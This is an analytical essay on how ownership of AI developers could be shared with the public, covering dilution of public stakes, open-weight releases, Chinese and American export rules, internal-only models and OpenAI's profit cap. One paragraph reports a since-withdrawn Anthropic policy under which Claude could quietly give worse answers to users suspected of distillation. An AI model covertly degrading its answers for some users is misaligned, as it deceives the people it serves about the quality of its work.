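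The owners' 1% spending rate is an assumption about very rich people. If they spent 3%, the fund's share would still be 41% after 20 years, and if they earned 16% by investing better than the fund, its share would be 29%. Citizens might also save some of their payments, which would spread private ownership even as the fund's share fell.

A government could keep the fund's share at half by moving 2% of the owners' capital into it every year. Both halves would then grow at 12%, and the fund could keep paying 5%. But a permanent levy like this would probably discourage investment.

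### New shares, sales and buybacks

When a company sells new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, every earlier holder keeps 90% of their previous percentage. A 5% public stake falls to 4.5% after one such round and to 3.3% after four (5% × 0.9^4).

Dilution doesn't by itself make the fund poorer. If a company worth $90 billion sells $10 billion of new shares at a fair price, it becomes worth $100 billion. The fund's stake falls from 5% to 4.5%, but it is still worth $4.5 billion. The fund loses money only if the company sells shares too cheaply or gives staff more shares than their work is worth. But all the new capital belongs to private investors, so the public ends up with a smaller part of the industry.

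The fund could keep its percentage by buying a proportionate part of every new stock issue. Keeping a 5% stake in OpenAI through the $122 billion round of March 2026 would have cost $6.1 billion. The Sanders bill would spare the fund this cost by requiring companies to give it matching shares for free, at the other owners' expense.

Dilution should slow if AI companies become profitable enough to pay for their own data centres. It could even reverse, since mature companies often buy back shares. If a company bought back 2% of its shares each year and the fund sold none, a 5% stake would grow to 7.5% in 20 years. If instead the fund had to sell 5% of its holding each year to pay citizens, and the company held four funding rounds, the stake would fall to 1.2%.

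### Which developers have stopped publishing their models?

Older models soon fall behind, so open models keep their place in the market only if developers go on publishing new ones.

Meta is the most important developer to have pulled back from open release. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that safety concerns would make the company careful about what it published. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which *Large Language Models Proved Smaller Can Win* (Voss, 2026) describes as its first fully closed flagship. Meta partly changed course in October, when it launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) points out that Meta now has one model to sell and another to give away, and makes no money directly from either. Meta would therefore lose little income by changing course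 again.

Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls Muse Spark Open easily the strongest open model made in America, but its licence is restrictive. A company that uses the model in its products and earns more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta. Other open developers have similar terms, which let them claim part of the revenue when someone else hosts their model. Such terms partly undo an open release, because hosts have to add the developer's cut to their prices, which lets closed competitors charge more. Lambert expects many users to ignore Meta's licence, at least until a court enforces it.

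Other companies have become more open. In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of a model from its top "Max" class for the first time, according to a Chinese-language report by 吕 (2026), *头部厂商密集更新开源模型，押注下一场AI角力赛道*. The report describes xAI as taking a middle course, publishing older models and keeping the newest closed. The report also gives a commercial reason for openness, since a strong open model cuts closed competitors' profits and leaves them less to spend on their next model. That is a good reason for a company to publish its work while it is behind, but not once it has caught up.

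So far, open models have kept pace. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put them about four months behind closed ones in September, and noted that Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. The report also recorded the first rise in an open model's list price, when DeepSeek raised its output price by 2.3 to 4.6 times in August. A price rise is much less serious than a withdrawal, because other hosts can offer the same model for less.

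The bigger weakness is dependence on one country. By Mozilla's count, seven of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August were open models built in China. In July, Chinese officials discussed new limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month, President Xi Jinping gave a speech that encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

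In October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the proposal would exempt technology already in the public domain through open source. The draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

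The draft covers running a model overseas if the model contains restricted technology, but not internet access to a model that stays on the developer's machines, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A developer could therefore find it easier to sell access to a new model than to publish it. Foreign customers would then still have a cheap Chinese service, but without the competition between hosts that keeps its price low. According to a commentary in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the proposal shows that Beijing can cut off the supply, but there is no sign that it intends to do so now.

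### The American rule on rented chips

Chinese developers have got round American limits on chip exports by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The American export-control agency says the rule is intended to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, or a little over a third of the computing power that DeepSeek used to train V3. Data centres already above the limit have 90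 days to get a licence. The limit also applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so a developer can't avoid it by spreading the work across them.

Chinese developers were already having trouble with distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking it. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say these defences helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, and that the chip rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, according to Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

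A longer delay would let closed developers charge more despite competition from open models. Suppose users will pay $3 extra for a closed model that is four months ahead, and this premium grows in proportion to the lead. At nine months, they would pay $6.75 extra. With running costs of $2, the highest price a closed developer could charge would rise from $5 to $8.75, and its margin would more than double.

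These forecasts come from people with an interest in the outcome, and Chinese developers have often done well with limited computing power. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size. American developers could also fill part of the gap. Lambert estimates that Muse Spark Open and a new model from the start-up Reflection roughly halved the distance between the best American and Chinese open models.

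Blocking distillation has its own drawbacks. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen Claude's answers for users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic withdrew it after researchers complained. Companies have a fair reason to stop competitors from copying their work cheaply, but such a policy could also affect scientists who are only studying how models learn.

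### Models that never leave the company

OpenAI and Anthropic have much stronger models than the ones they sell. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", though the company may hold models back.

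A company can still earn money from a model it never releases. It could use the model to design drugs or write software, and then sell the results. If this work brought in $100 billion a year in profit, a public fund with 5% of the shares would have a claim to $5 billion. People who depend on open models or a public computing service would have no access to the model, and would gain only as customers for whatever the company chose to make.

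Shareholders might not do well either. A developer that can't sell access to its best model has to recover the cost of training some other way, and it may have no experience of making medicines. Mills describes an intermediate possibility, in which companies offer outsiders the model's abilities through products for business, science and mathematics.

Keeping models internal would also slow down open developers, because they can't distil models they can't query. By contrast, if closed developers stopped training and open ones did not, the gap between them would close within months.

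### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap?

A company can promise to direct its profits to a public purpose, but it may not keep that promise when it needs to raise money. OpenAI started as a nonprofit. When it took outside investment, it limited investors' returns to at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit was to receive everything above that. The 2025 restructuring replaced the limit with ordinary shares, including the nonprofit foundation's 26%.

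The table compares the two arrangements for a company whose investors put in $1 billion at the 100-times limit. It assumes that investors receive everything up to the limit.

| Total the company ever pays out | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
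| $10 trillion | $9.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Shares are better for the nonprofit than the cap if the company does moderately well, but much worse if it makes the enormous profits that transformative AI might bring. The cap was therefore a kind of insurance against extreme concentration. OpenAI's investors put in far more than $1 billion, so in reality the two arrangements would have broken even at a much higher figure. OpenAI also said that donations and capped returns could not pay for the computing it needed. If that was true, the nonprofit traded most of the profit of a company that might have fallen behind for a quarter of the profit of one that kept up.

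The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how market pressure makes companies abandon social aims. In their account, a small shareholder may prefer a responsible company but still sell to a less scrupulous bidder who offers a high price, because one small holding won't decide whether the bid succeeds. Directors know this and put profit first to avoid a takeover.

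The Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that the pressure on OpenAI came from its employees and Microsoft. The company had protected its board from ordinary shareholders but had given valuable stakes to both. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" because they share in the profit and the company can't work without them. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left.

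The employees had a strong financial reason to act, though they may also have trusted Altman. A share sale completed three months later valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. During the dispute, some outside investors had considered writing their holdings down to zero.

The chapter also discusses evidence on the other side, from the many European companies that foundations own or control. Research has found that these companies are relatively profitable and tend to keep to their purpose. For example, a foundation has long controlled the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, with about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes. OpenAI's foundation similarly combines a minority stake with control of the board. The arrangement seems to work best when the foundation's directors stay separate from the managers and think of themselves as the company's owners.

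Anthropic's structure may be weaker in this respect. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and only the company and its larger shareholders can sue them. Those shareholders might sue trustees for hurting profits but are unlikely to sue them for neglecting safety. The founders' special share now protects Anthropic from a takeover, but the company still depends on Amazon and Google for computing.

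One remedy in the chapter is for a company to borrow at a low interest rate on the condition that the debt turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. This would discourage the owners from changing the mission, because they would lose part of the company. Finding enough lenders willing to accept a low return would be difficult, especially for a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars.

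### Nationalisation and capital flight

A market crash could move the mixture toward public ownership. Schneier and Sanders think a crash is possible because frontier models lose their value within months and competitors give away similar ones. Open models could therefore lead to nationalisation by making private developers unprofitable.

A crash would at least make the companies cheap to buy. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $3 trillion in late 2026, by the broadest count. If they lost 90% of that, the American government could buy both for $300 billion, but a public fund that already owned 5% would see its holding fall from $150 billion to $15 billion.

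Public stakes that begin as rescues tend to be temporary. The US Treasury owned about 61% of General Motors after the company's bankruptcy in 2009 and sold its last shares in 2013, recovering over $10 billion less than it had put in. Britain's government once owned 84% of the Royal Bank of Scotland, now NatWest, and finished selling in 2025. Both governments had promised from the start to sell.

In a security crisis, the AI companies might still be very valuable, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. The government could instead take control of the companies and leave their ownership unchanged. It did this with the country's railways during the First World War, running them from December 1917, paying their owners an income based on earlier profits, and returning them in 1920. A similar takeover of AI companies would change who makes decisions but might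 do nothing to reduce inequality. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, sees both Washington and Beijing moving toward this kind of control as they come to treat the strongest models as strategic assets.

Even the possibility of seizure can reduce investment. Suppose investors want an average return of 10% and see a 2% chance each year of losing everything. They will build only if the project returns at least 12.2% in the years when nothing is seized. A project that would return 11% will be built in another country or not built.

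France shows how this can move a mixture towards public ownership and back. François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981 after promising to nationalise banks and large industrial companies. Investors moved money abroad, and the government tightened its controls on foreign exchange. It took over five industrial groups and 39 banks in 1982, and a new government began selling them in 1986.

AI developers could move staff and model weights more easily than a French bank could move its branches, though their existing data centres would have to stay. The new American chip rule may discourage developers from leaving. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but many companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. A developer that moved its headquarters abroad could lose that exemption when it needed to build new data centres.

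### Which forces reinforce one another?

Chip limits, better defences against distillation and internal-only models all widen the lead of closed models over open ones. A wider lead raises closed developers' profits, and their owners save most of what they earn. Together these forces could move a mixture toward private ownership much faster than any one of them would alone.

Public shares offset some of this. When closed developers earn more, a public fund that owns part of them earns more too. The companies also have less need to sell new shares, so the fund's percentage falls more slowly. When open models are strong, users save money, but the fund's income falls and the companies are more likely to need new investors or a rescue. A public with both shares and good open models is therefore less exposed to either outcome than a public with only one of them. But a fund that profits from closed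 models also gives voters a reason to stop paying for open ones.

The table sets out rules that could hold the public part of a mixture roughly steady.

| Rule | What it counters | Who bears the cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed percentage of every share issue | Dilution | Other shareholders, or taxpayers if the fund buys its shares | Companies raise less money or avoid the country |
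| Payouts limited to 3% of the fund | Half of the gap in saving | Citizens, for about 28 years | Voters demand more |
| Yearly transfer of 1% of private capital to the fund | The other half of the gap | Private owners | Owners invest less or leave |
| Assured money for open models | Withdrawal by private developers | Taxpayers or the fund | Developers can't get enough chips |

The payout limit is the easiest to put in place, because it needs nobody's cooperation and can apply from the fund's first day. Alaska's experience suggests it would last longer if the government had other taxes to pay for public services. The transfer of private capital would probably be the hardest to keep, since a small, wealthy group would have a strong reason to fight it every year.

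The public fund could pay for open models, and this funding matters most if private developers stop publishing. A 5% stake in OpenAI and Anthropic would pay about $7.5 billion a year at a 5% payout rate, once the companies earned enough to support it. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions, so this money might pay for one or more open models every year. The funding would rise when closed developers became more profitable, which is when customers would most need a cheaper alternative.

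The fund would then be spending its income on something that reduces its future income. A fund manager told to maximise returns would refuse, so the law would have to require the spending. Even then, money would not be enough during a chip shortage. In a shortage, a government could reserve time on public computers for developers who agree to publish their models. This would help domestic developers, but not the Chinese companies that publish most of the open models people use now.
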